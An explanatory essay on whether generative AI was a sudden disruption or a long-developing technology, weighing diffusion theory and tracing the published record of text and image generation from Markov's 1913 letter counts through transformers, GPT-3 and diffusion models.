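# Is Generative AI a Sudden Disruption or a Long-Developing Technology?

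## What "sudden" and "long-developing" can mean

Generative artificial intelligence (generative AI) is software that learns from many examples to produce new text, images, sound or video. The public first encountered it in 2022, when several image generators came out and the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November. Since then, some accounts have described it as a sudden disruption and others as a long-developing technology, and these descriptions appear to contradict each other.

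Steve Carroll, writing for the legal publisher LexisNexis, writes that generative AI turned from a science-fiction idea into a transformational technology in a matter of months. Other accounts trace it back decades. TechTarget's *History of generative AI innovations spans 9 decades* begins in 1932, with a mechanical translating machine by the inventor Georges Artsrouni. Writers who favour the long history disagree about its length because they are dating different things. MIT News (2023) traces the technology to more than 50 years of research, while Montfort, in *The Living History and Surprising Diversity of Computer-Generated Text*, presents an anthology that covers seven decades of machine-written English. Peddie (2026), in *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing*, settles on "close to 50 years", but for AI as a whole, and grants that it can seem to have arrived all at once with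 ChatGPT.

### The basic terms

A generative model learns the patterns in a set of examples and produces new examples like them. The histories by Peddie and TechTarget both include systems that do not fit this definition. ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, produced text from rules Joseph Weizenbaum wrote by hand rather than learning from examples. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, learned from examples but could only name what a picture showed. Without such entries, the timelines are much shorter, but they still begin long before 2022.

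A language model is a generative model of text. It assigns a probability to each possible next word or word-piece, given the words so far. The probability of a whole text is then the product of these steps:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". To write, a computer picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. MIT News offers the Markov chain, which takes its name from the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, as an early example of generative AI. In its simplest form it ignores everything except the last word. If "the" occurs 100 times in the example text and "cat" follows it five times, the probability of "cat" after "the" is 0.05. Anyone with a pencil and enough patience could build such a model. It satisfies the definition of a language model just as fully as the system behind ChatGPT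 does, and it cannot hold a conversation, so the age of the category is poor evidence about the age of the abilities.

Modern language models replace the table of counts with a neural network, a large mathematical function made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the outcome on. Training sets the weights. The University of Central Florida describes it for beginners as a cycle: predict the next piece of a text, compare the prediction with the real text, adjust, and repeat. The usual measure of error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. With natural logarithms, the error is about 3.0 when p is 0.05, about 0.7 when p is 0.5, and zero when p is 1. Each adjustment shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

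Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, and it grows with the number of weights and the amount of text. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance, so a new method that matches last year's score with half the calculations is twice as efficient. Compute and efficiency can change separately. For example, a developer can improve a model without any new idea by training a known kind of network for longer on more text. Much of the disagreement over whether generative AI was "new" is about how to describe this kind of improvement.

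### From invention to diffusion

A technology also goes through several steps between the laboratory and wide use. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates four of them. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, that improve what AI can do. Innovation is the development of products that people and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use the technology. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, and it may require changes in norms, laws and how firms work. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives a legal example: a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when large numbers of law firms adopt the tool.

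In the slides for a World Bank talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation. He gives an example of each stage, a way to measure it and some things that slow it down. The uplift studies in the second row are experiments that compare people's work with and without an AI product.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
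| Invention (methods and capabilities) | Large language models | Benchmarks, i.e. standard tests | Researchers herding around popular ideas |
| Innovation (products) | A code editor with AI | Uplift studies | The gap between capability and reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms |

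Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say they adapted the scheme from diffusion-of-innovations theory. The standard text of that theory is *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) by the American sociologist Everett Rogers, who studied how a new practice spreads from a few early adopters to the majority. The distinction between invention and innovation is older and goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who held that only innovations matter economically.

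*On Geniuses and Heroes* (Ballandonne, 2017) compares Schumpeter with the sociologist Seabury Gilfillan, who concluded from studying the history of the ship that important inventions grow by tiny additions. Schumpeter wrote in 1939 that if change comes in small enough steps, exact dates and sharp divisions between epochs lose almost all meaning. But his own theory stressed "jerks or jumps". He distinguished a shop that grows into a department store through endless small adaptations from a break in the way people produce things. Gilfillan drew no line between invention and innovation, which may be part of why the two men were not addressing the same question. In a footnote, Schumpeter says he substantially accepts Gilfillan's theory of invention but adopts another point of view for his own purposes. This position allows for inventions that accumulate slowly and innovations that enter the economy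 abruptly, although Ballandonne reads Schumpeter as believing in discontinuity at both stages.

The economist Rupert Maclaurin turned these ideas into a sequence in the 1940s and 1950s, according to Godin in UNU-MERIT's *The Linear Model of Innovation*. It ran from basic research through applied research and development to production and diffusion. Economists have since largely given up the idea that the stages follow one another in strict order. Narayanan and Kapoor also depart from that order, describing innovation and diffusion as a feedback loop. In their example of self-driving cars, better cars could drive in more realistic conditions, the driving yielded better data, and the data improved the cars, over more than two decades.

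Everyday talk tends to confuse diffusion with deployment, which means making a product available to users, whether or not they use it. An internet company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people in an afternoon. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after "thinking" models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply with the release of GPT-5, which switched between models automatically. The ability was already there, and the product's design was a large part of what had limited its use.

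Popularisation is the point at which a technology becomes widely known and the general public tries it. The Ringer (2023) distinguishes this from invention, writing that generative AI "wasn't invented in 2023", the year it became a hit. A Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT one year on* describes the change through the researcher Sasha Luccioni, who in 2022 was still being asked at business conferences what artificial intelligence is. A technology can become popular before it has diffused, since trying a chatbot once doesn't change how people do their jobs. It can also diffuse first, as AI did years earlier through web search and machine translation, which few users thought of as AI.

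### Four questions in one word

"Sudden" can describe generative AI's methods, its abilities, its use by the public, or its effects on work and institutions. Each meaning requires a different kind of evidence.

To date the methods, one can list the parts of a 2022 system and look up when each was first described in print. If every part had been published years earlier, the system was not a sudden invention, however much it startled people. Publication dates are limited evidence, though, because a paper can show that an idea existed without showing that it worked well or that the computers of the day could have made it work.

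Judging whether abilities jumped requires scores on the same test over several years and a rule for what counts as a jump. A discontinuity is a jump in a measured trend that is large compared with its earlier rate of progress. If scores had been rising by two points a year and then rose by 20 in a single year, that would be a decade's progress at the old rate. A high score with no earlier scores for comparison shows only that the system is good at the test. The test may also be a poor measure of the ability in question. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the exam rewards the recall of memorised knowledge and leaves out most of what lawyers do. Narayanan's first stage combines methods and capabilities, but they need to be separated here because more training compute can give an old method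 new abilities.

Public use is, up to a point, the easiest thing to count, because companies publish user numbers and survey researchers ask people directly. But a person who tried a chatbot once and a person who works with one all day both count as one user, so how often and how many hours people use it matter as much as the number of users.

Effects on work and institutions appear in output per hour, employment, how firms organise tasks, and the laws governments pass. These indicators change slowly. They also change for many reasons at once, so it is hard to tell how much is due to AI.

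In the United States in August 2024, the spread of generative AI looked sudden when measured by the share of people using it, but was hard to detect in the share of work hours. According to a study by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40% of American adults were using generative AI less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. The same study estimated that between 0.5% and 3.5% of all work hours were AI-assisted, equivalent to a rise in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. This implies a gain of about 25% in each assisted hour.

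### The main positions

Some researchers thought ChatGPT was technically unremarkable. In an interview for Science News' *Generative AI grabbed headlines this year. Here's why and what's next*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that language models had existed for years. She said the new elements were their scale (more training, more data and more connections in the network) and an interface that anybody could use. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made similar remarks soon after the launch. These remarks are about ChatGPT's methods, and people who agree with them can still disagree about its effects.

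Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" view is mainly about AI's effects. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, is used across most of the economy and prompts further inventions. They call AI "normal" but still expect profound effects, which they think will take decades because products, habits and institutions change slowly. They accept that methods may improve suddenly but deny that this would suddenly transform the economy.

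The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written in mid-2025, takes the opposite side. It expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. It also disputes the view that AI will spread slowly, arguing that a system so general and so like a human assistant fits easily into existing work, and that people take it up without waiting for their employers. In *AI 2027*, the project's April 2025 scenario of rapid progress towards superhuman AI, how fast the average firm adopts AI matters less than how fast the AI companies, the government and the military do. Yet the paper states that there are "no discontinuities in our model". It compares the growth it expects to the face of Mount Everest, continuous but extremely steep. The two camps therefore agree that no single moment of rupture is likely, but disagree about how steep the growth will be.

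They also disagree about the reference class, the past cases a forecaster treats as similar to the present one. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the Substack writer oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first and that people could have predicted something like it, but denies that this places AI in a line with earlier technologies. In May 2026, more than a year after Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, the journalist Derek Thompson still treated "Is artificial intelligence normal?" as the fundamental question in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*.

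## The published record of text and image generation, 1913 to 2022

### Markov and Shannon count by hand

On 23 January 1913, Andrey Markov reported to the Imperial Academy of Sciences in St Petersburg on the vowels and consonants in *Eugene Onegin*, Alexander Pushkin's novel in verse. He had counted them with pencil and paper in the first 20,000 letters, about an eighth of the poem, leaving out spaces and punctuation. American Scientist's *First Links in the Markov Chain* (2013) gives his totals as 8,638 vowels, 11,362 consonants, and 1,104 places where a vowel followed a vowel. If each letter had been independent of the one before it, he should have found about 3,731 such places.

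Dividing the counts gives the probability of a vowel or a consonant after each kind of letter. A vowel followed a vowel 1,104 times out of 8,638, or 12.8% of the time.

| | Next letter is a vowel | Next letter is a consonant |
|---|---|---|
| After a vowel | 12.8% | 87.2% |
| After a consonant | 66.3% | 33.7% |

These four numbers are a small but complete model of the poem. Scientific American's *A Random Walk through the English Language* points out that they are enough to produce "fake Pushkin", though only as an endless string of vowels and consonants in the right proportions. Markov never generated such text. He was using the poem in a dispute with the Moscow mathematician Pavel Nekrasov over the law of large numbers, which says that averages settle down as the sample grows. Nekrasov had argued that social statistics such as crime figures obey this law, that it applies only to independent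 events, and that human acts must therefore be free. Markov had proved in 1906 that the law also holds for some chains of dependent events, and the poem gave him a real case to check. Link's *Traces of the Mouth* notes that he did not comment further on what his findings meant. Sabatini's *Markov reads Pushkin, again* (2026) argues that models this simple, with some coarse linguistic labels added, can serve as a general framework for comparing poetry.

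A generative model estimates patterns from examples and uses them to produce new examples. Markov's 1913 study did only the first. Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, added the second in his 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. He treated written English as a random process over 27 symbols, the letters and the space, and composed six samples, each using more of the statistics of real English than the last.

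| What the sample takes into account | How it begins |
|---|---|
| Nothing: all symbols equally likely | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ |
| How common each letter is | OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS |
| Pairs of letters | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE |
| Triples of letters | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT |
| How common each word is | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD |
| Pairs of words | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON |

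To make the letter-pair sample, Shannon opened a book at random and wrote down a letter. He then turned to another page, read until he met that letter again, wrote down the letter that followed, and repeated the procedure with the new letter. He made the word-pair sample the same way. He observed that the samples stay coherent over about twice the range used to make them, and he stopped at pairs of words because the next stage would have taken enormous labour.

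The paper also provided a way to measure how well a model predicts text. Shannon's entropy, H = −Σ p log p, is the average value of −log p for a predictor that knows the true probabilities, and no model can do better on average. Developers of language models still try to reduce the same error, −log p. Shannon put the redundancy of English at roughly 50%, counting only patterns that span up to about eight letters, which means that the structure of the language determines about half of what people write.

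It took a surprisingly long time for anyone to generate text this way on a computer. *A Brief History of Markov Chains*, a timeline its author calls sketchy, lists computer music from 1957, whose composers set the transition probabilities by hand, and a 1963 cantata with sung nonsense built from the statistics of speech sounds. The earliest clear case of a computer writing text this way is in a 1976 textbook by William Bennett, who cited neither Markov nor Shannon. A table of letter pairs has only 729 entries, so a lack of computing power can hardly explain the whole 28-year delay. Perhaps few people saw a use for the output. The science writer Brian Hayes brought the technique to a wide readership in 1983, presenting it as a way of "turning literature into drivel".

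### Why counting runs out

The obvious way to improve on Shannon's samples is to take more words into account. A text's probability is the product of its next-word probabilities, and in principle each of these depends on all the words before it. The trouble lies in estimating them, since nearly every long run of words is unique. An n-gram model cuts the history down to the last n − 1 words. A trigram model, with n = 3, keeps two of them when it predicts wₜ, the word at position t:

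P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) ≈ P(wₜ | wₜ₋₂, wₜ₋₁)

Even this requires far more text than anyone had. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 20,000³, or 8 trillion, three-word sequences. A collection of 14 million words contains at most 14 million of them, fewer than two in every million. Most of the missing sequences are nonsense, but many are good English. Plain counting assigns them a probability of zero, and because the probabilities are multiplied together, any text containing one of them also gets a probability of zero. Counting longer sequences is impractical, since a full table for ten words in a row from a vocabulary of 100,000 would need 10⁵⁰ − 1 separate numbers.

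Engineers patched the holes by falling back on shorter sequences. A standard recipe, which Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer of IBM's speech-recognition group published in 1980, blends several tables:

P(w) = α₃ P(w | last two words) + α₂ P(w | last word) + α₁ P(w alone) + α₀ / V

Here V is the size of the vocabulary and the α's add up to 1. The weight on the two-word history is larger where that history is common in the training text. This blending worked well enough that speech recognisers used it for decades. It has two defects that counting more text does not fix. A trigram model cannot connect "either" with an "or" that comes ten words later. It also treats every word as equally unlike every other word, so a thousand sentences about cats contribute nothing to its predictions about dogs.

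### Word vectors and the neural language model

Yoshua Bengio's group at the University of Montreal attacked both defects at a conference at the end of 2000, and the proceedings appeared in 2001. Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent, in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, replaced each word with a vector, a list of 30 to 100 numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Their program looked up the vectors of the last few words, joined them end to end and fed the result into a neural network. The network computed a score yᵢ for each word i in the vocabulary, and a formula with the name softmax turned the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

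P(next word is i) = e^yᵢ / Σⱼ e^yⱼ

The vectors started out random, and training adjusted them along with the network's weights, so that words used in similar contexts ended up with similar coordinates. In the group's example, the training text contains "The cat is walking in the bedroom" and the model must later assign a probability to "A dog was running in a room". A trigram model finds no match. The neural model has "dog" near "cat" and "room" near "bedroom", and its output is a smooth function of these coordinates, so the new sentence also receives a fair probability. Each training sentence therefore affects the probabilities of a huge number of similar sentences, including ones absent from the training text. The number of weights grows only in proportion to the vocabulary and the length of the context, whereas a table of counts grows exponentially with the length.

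The group measured the result in perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p. A perplexity of 250 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 250 equally likely words. On the Brown corpus, about 1.2 million words of mixed American English, the best neural system reached 258 and a blended trigram model reached 348. The gain came from learning the vectors. When the group calculated the vectors beforehand from word statistics and kept them fixed, perplexity was 345.8, barely better than the trigram model. When training could change the vectors, the same network reached 265.

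A longer journal version, *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003), compared the network with stronger rivals, and its advantage shrank. The best counting model on the Brown corpus now scored 312, against 252 for a neural network blended with a trigram. On 14 million words of Associated Press news the figures were 117 and 109, an improvement of roughly 8%, and training took three weeks on 40 processors. The paper's formula gives the news model about 12 million weights. Someone reading this in 2003 could reasonably have concluded that the method needed a lot of computation for a small gain. But the network had made only five passes through the news text in those three weeks, and the group saw no sign that it had begun to memorise its training data, so longer training might well have helped.

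The Montreal group acknowledged earlier work in its papers, tracing learned vectors for symbols to Geoffrey Hinton's work in 1986 and citing neural networks for language from 1991. Also in 1986, David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works backwards through a network to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error (versions of it go back to the 1970s). In 1990, ten years before Bengio's model, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small neural network to predict the next word of artificial sentences two or three words long, from a vocabulary of 29 words. Bengio and his colleagues claimed that their contribution was scale and a statistical treatment of real text, which seems fair.

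### Recurrent networks and the problem of memory

Bengio's network still looked at a fixed window of a few words. Elman's was of a different kind, a recurrent network, and in principle it had no such limit. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary, the hidden state, which it updates at each step:

hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the current word's vector and hₜ₋₁ the summary so far. Information from the first word can survive to the hundredth, but only by passing through the update 99 times. Training has the same difficulty in reverse, because the correction for a mistake at word 100 has to travel back through all those steps to reach the weights' treatment of word 1. If every step shrinks the signal by a tenth, then after 100 steps 0.9¹⁰⁰ of it remains, or about 0.003%. The network in effect never finds out that the early word mattered.

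Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the best-known remedy in 1997 under the name long short-term memory, or LSTM. They added a second store, the cell, which the network changes mainly by addition. In the version that became standard, after a revision around 2000, the update is

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

where gₜ is the new information and the "gates" fₜ and iₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates afresh at each step. With fₜ near 1 and iₜ near 0 the cell keeps its content almost unchanged, and the training signal passes back through it with little loss. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's artificial test problems had gaps of more than 1,000 steps between a clue and the moment when the network needed it.

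In 2011 Ilya Sutskever, James Martens and Hinton trained a recurrent network to generate text letter by letter. Training took five days on eight graphics processors (GPUs, chips that perform many simple calculations at once). The text had real words and mostly plausible grammar but made little sense. By 2014 researchers were also joining two recurrent networks for translation. One network, the encoder, read the source sentence and compressed it into a single vector. The other, the decoder, was a language model that wrote the translation, and its predictions also depended on that vector.

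A vector of fixed length has to hold a sentence of five words or of fifty, and the long ones suffered. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate vector hⱼ for every source word j. Before writing each target word i, the decoder scores every source word for relevance (eᵢⱼ), turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors:

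αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)  cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

If two source words score 2 and 0, for instance, their exponentials are 7.39 and 1, and their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. A small network calculates the scores and is trained with the rest of the system, so nobody has to specify which French word corresponds to which English one. When translating "European Economic Area", the system put most weight on "Area" while writing "zone", then moved to "Economic" and then to "European".

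They called this mechanism attention. In results from September 2014, it raised the score on an English–French test from 17.8 to 26.8 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. Performance also held steady on sentences of 50 words or more, whereas the system without attention deteriorated sharply on long sentences. Moses, a conventional program built on tables of phrases, still scored higher, at 33.3. The new system narrowly beat it, 36.2 to 35.6, only after longer training and only on sentences with no words outside its 30,000-word vocabulary.

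### The transformer

Attention gave the decoder direct access to every source word, but the encoder and decoder remained recurrent, and a recurrent network must finish each step before starting the next. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) treats this as a second big problem with such networks, alongside the loss of memory. Training time grows with the length of the text, however many processors are available. GPUs had become fast by doing thousands of calculations at once, and recurrent networks left much of that capacity idle.

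Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence. In their design, the transformer, every word in a text exchanges information with the others through attention. For each word the network computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The match between one word's query and another word's key determines how much of the second word's value flows to the first. With all the queries stacked into a matrix Q, and the keys and values into K and V, the whole operation is one formula:

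Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The product QKᵀ contains the score for every pair of words. dₖ is the length of the key vectors, and dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The transformer runs eight of these calculations in parallel in each layer, so that each can pick up different relations between words. Since the formula doesn't depend on word order, the transformer also adds a pattern of numbers to each word's vector to encode its position. When the model writes text, a mask blocks information from later words, so the model follows the next-word formula.

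A single step now connects any two words, however far apart they are in the text, and a computer can process all positions of a training text at the same time. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so 1,000 words make a million pairs.

On English–German translation, the larger of two transformers scored 28.4 BLEU after training for three and a half days on eight GPUs. The best earlier score was 26.4, from a group of convolutional networks, which process words in parallel but relate distant words only through a stack of layers. Training that group took about three times as much compute as the larger transformer. Google's group of recurrent networks had scored 26.3 with about eight times as much compute as the larger transformer. The smaller transformer scored 27.3, higher than both groups, with about a twenty-third of the convolutional group's compute, which is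 a large gain in algorithmic efficiency in the strict sense.

"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, credits earlier work for many of the model's components. Attention dates from 2014. Dot-product attention, which scores a match by multiplying two vectors together, also already existed, and the paper describes it as identical to the transformer's version except for the division by √dₖ. Other researchers had already used self-attention, in which the words of a single text attend to one another. The transformer's layers also depend on residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that very deep networks remain trainable. Kaiming He and colleagues had published these in 2015 for image recognition. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers in each layer within a steady range, dates from 2016, and the Adam training procedure from 2014.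 The paper presents the transformer as the first model of its kind to rely entirely on self-attention. Omitting the step-by-step processing of earlier models allowed it to use the available hardware.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

The transformer was introduced in 2017 for translation. In June 2018, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI, described a language model built from the transformer's decoder half. The model later became known as GPT-1. The researchers wanted better performance on tasks such as question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another, for which human-labelled examples were scarce but ordinary text was abundant. So they first trained the network to predict the next word of unlabelled text (pre-training), then trained it a little further on the labelled examples for each task (fine-tuning).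 It scored 72.8 on GLUE, a collection of language tests, against an earlier best of 68.9. The aim was to improve language understanding, and the ability to generate text was a by-product of the training method.

GPT-2 followed in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, each mainly a larger version of the model before it. GPT-1 had roughly 100 million parameters (adjustable weights), GPT-2 had 1.5 billion and GPT-3 had 175 billion. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text and GPT-3 on 570. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) call their approach a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which summarises a discussion among researchers in October 2020, calls GPT-2 and GPT-3 functionally similar. *Dive into Deep Learning*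 (2021), a textbook, notes only one difference in their architecture, in the pattern of which words attend to which.

The way people could use the model did change. GPT-1 needed fine-tuning for each new task. With GPT-3, Brown and colleagues left the weights unchanged and described the task in the input, using either an instruction alone or some worked examples, typically 10 to 100. The model answered by continuing the text. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The last score matched or beat the scores of all fine-tuned systems that also had no documents to consult. Giving the model tasks this way began with GPT-2, which answered only 4% of a comparable set of questions correctly. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

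The researchers at the October 2020 discussion found it remarkable that this ability came only from a larger model and more data. Brown's group had partly expected it, since earlier measurements had shown prediction error falling smoothly as models grew. GPT-3's methods therefore date from 2018 or even 2017, although its abilities date from 2020. Two and a half years after GPT-3, ChatGPT added training on human ratings of answers, a technique that Paul Christiano and colleagues had published in 2017 for simulated robots and video games.

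Scientific American describes what GPT-3 learns as "a gigantic Markov chain" that chooses the next word based on the previous 500, where Shannon chose the next letter based on the previous two. This is formally correct, because GPT-3's probabilities for the next word-piece depend on at most the previous 2,048 pieces. But Markov and Shannon got their probabilities by counting. With GPT-3's vocabulary of about 50,000 pieces, a table of counts would need a row for each of more than 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ possible inputs, while the universe contains perhaps 10⁸⁰ atoms. GPT-3 therefore uses a form of model from 1913, but practically all of its method for obtaining the probabilities dates from 1986 or later.

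### Pictures and the sum over everything

Image generation has a separate record, and its early history centers on a problem that mostly doesn't arise with text. The next-word formula breaks a text into small choices, and for each choice softmax only has to sum scores over the vocabulary. A picture has no natural first pixel. A model that assigns a probability to a whole picture must make the probabilities of all possible pictures add up to 1, and there are far too many possible pictures to compute that sum.

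The Boltzmann machine, which David Ackley, Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski published in 1985, meets this problem head on. It is a network of units that are each either on or off. Every configuration x of the units has an energy E(x), which is low when units with a strong positive connection are on together, and the probability of a configuration is

P(x) = e^(−E(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^(−E) over all configurations. Learning strengthens a connection when its two units are on together more often in the training data than in the machine's own random behaviour, and weakens it in the opposite case. To generate something new, one lets the units flip at random, in accordance with the energies, until the machine settles into its typical behaviour. This is a full generative model by any definition, and the principle works for pictures. But a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴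 configurations, about 10²³⁶. Nobody can calculate Z, and estimating it by random flipping is slow. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski demonstrated learning on small coding puzzles. Only in 2006, with a simplified machine and a shortcut in training, did Hinton and two colleagues produce convincing handwritten digits.

Later methods avoid the sum in various ways. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced the variational autoencoder in December 2013. One network compresses a picture into a short code, and a second rebuilds the picture from it. The first network gives a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the code, and the program draws z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises codes that stray from a standard bell-shaped distribution. Because of this penalty, one can afterwards draw a random code from that distribution, feed it to the second network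 and get a new picture. The two training terms together give a lower bound on the picture's log-probability, and training raises this bound instead of computing Z. The generated pictures tended to be blurry.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues gave up on probabilities altogether in June 2014. Their generative adversarial network (GAN) also has two parts. The generator G turns random numbers z into pictures, and the discriminator D estimates the chance that a picture x is a real one from the training set. The two train against each other on the same quantity:

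min over G, max over D: average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks on one objective. The discriminator, D, is adjusted to increase it by telling real pictures from generated ones, and the generator, G, is adjusted to decrease it. Blurry pictures were easy to identify as generated, so training pushed G toward sharp ones. Training was unstable, and a generator could end up producing only a few convincing pictures. Still, GANs dominated image generation for about six years. In February 2019, well before the generative AI boom, many people first saw a generative model's output on a website that showed a new face of a nonexistent person at each visit.

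The method behind the image generators of 2022 is older than that website. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published diffusion models in 2015, taking the idea from the physics of how a drop of ink spreads through water. The program takes a training picture and adds a little random noise, many times over. If x₀ is the original and xₜ the picture after t steps, one step is

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ε

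where βₜ is a small number that sets the amount of noise and ε is fresh random noise for each pixel. With βₜ = 0.02 the step multiplies each pixel by 0.99 and adds noise of about 0.14 times standard size. All the steps up to t collapse into one:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ᾱₜ is the product of (1 − β) over those steps. In the settings that became the usual reference, β rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. By the end √ᾱ is about 0.006, so less than 1% of the original signal is left and the picture is, for practical purposes, static.

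Adding noise to a picture requires no learning, so the network only has to learn to remove it. During training, the program picks a picture and a step at random, adds all the noise for that step at once, and gives the network the noisy picture and the step number. The network estimates the noise, and training reduces the difference between that estimate and the noise added. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure static, removes a small part of the estimated noise, mixes in a little fresh noise, and repeats until it reaches step zero. Turning static into a picture in one step would be very hard to learn, but each of a thousand small steps is manageable.

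For five years diffusion was a minor line of research because GANs made better pictures. In June 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel published a version with a stronger network and a simpler training goal, the noise estimate just described, and their results rivalled those of good GANs. In 2021 two researchers at OpenAI used diffusion to make better pictures than the best GANs. Each picture still needed hundreds of passes through a large network at full resolution. In December 2021 Robin Rombach and colleagues reduced that computation by running diffusion on compressed pictures. In Stable Diffusion, the system that grew out of their work, a compressor turns an image of 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 numbers, into 16,384 numbers. Diffusion runs on this compressed form, and a decoder expands the result into a full-size image. Stability AI released the model publicly in August 2022,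 and it could run on a good home graphics card.

Stable Diffusion draws on several earlier methods, including variational autoencoders and GANs, which were rivals in 2014. Its compressor is a variational autoencoder that Rombach's group trained partly with a discriminator, as in a GAN, to keep the details sharp. The written prompt passes through a transformer from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of pictures and captions and published in early 2021. Attention then carries the prompt's content into the denoising network.

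### Programs that followed written rules

Popular histories usually begin with programs that belong to none of these lines. ELIZA, the 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, matched a typed sentence against patterns and rearranged it into a question. The British painter Harold Cohen began work around 1970 on AARON, a program that drew and later coloured pictures, and kept extending it until his death in 2016. Racter, a program by William Chamberlain and Thomas Etter, was credited with writing *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book of surreal prose published in 1984.

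ELIZA, AARON and Racter produced text and pictures, some of them more striking than anything from a trigram model. No part of these programs survives in ChatGPT or Stable Diffusion, and they are weak ancestors of the systems of 2022 because a programmer supplied the patterns in their output. When Cohen wanted AARON to draw a new kind of figure, he had to work out how to draw it and write the rules himself. AARON could not use examples, and a faster computer would only have produced the same drawings sooner. A learned model improves with more examples and more computing power, which is how GPT-2 became GPT-3.

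The computer music of 1957 and ELIZA are borderline cases. The music used Markov's mathematics, but the composers chose the probabilities themselves, so the program followed probabilistic rules that people had written. ELIZA has a better claim if the question is about products, because people in 1966 could already type to a machine and get a conversational reply. Some of them took the program more seriously than its author liked.

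### The dates, part by part

The table lists the main parts of ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion by the year researchers first published each one, counting preprints. It uses 2022 as the start of mass use. OpenAI did not publish ChatGPT's full design, so the ChatGPT entries rest on the assumption that it resembled GPT-3.

| Part | First published | Years to 2022 | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-symbol probabilities estimated from a text | 1913 | 109 | ChatGPT |
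| Writing by drawing from such probabilities | 1948 | 74 | ChatGPT |
| Backpropagation (popular form) | 1986 | 36 | Both |
| Learned vectors for words and other symbols | 1986 | 36 | Both |
| Neural language model of real text at scale | 2000 | 22 | ChatGPT |
| Variational autoencoder | 2013 | 9 | Stable Diffusion |
| Adversarial training | 2014 | 8 | Stable Diffusion |
| Attention | 2014 | 8 | Both |
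| Diffusion | 2015 | 7 | Stable Diffusion |
| Residual connections | 2015 | 7 | Both |
| Transformer | 2017 | 5 | Both |
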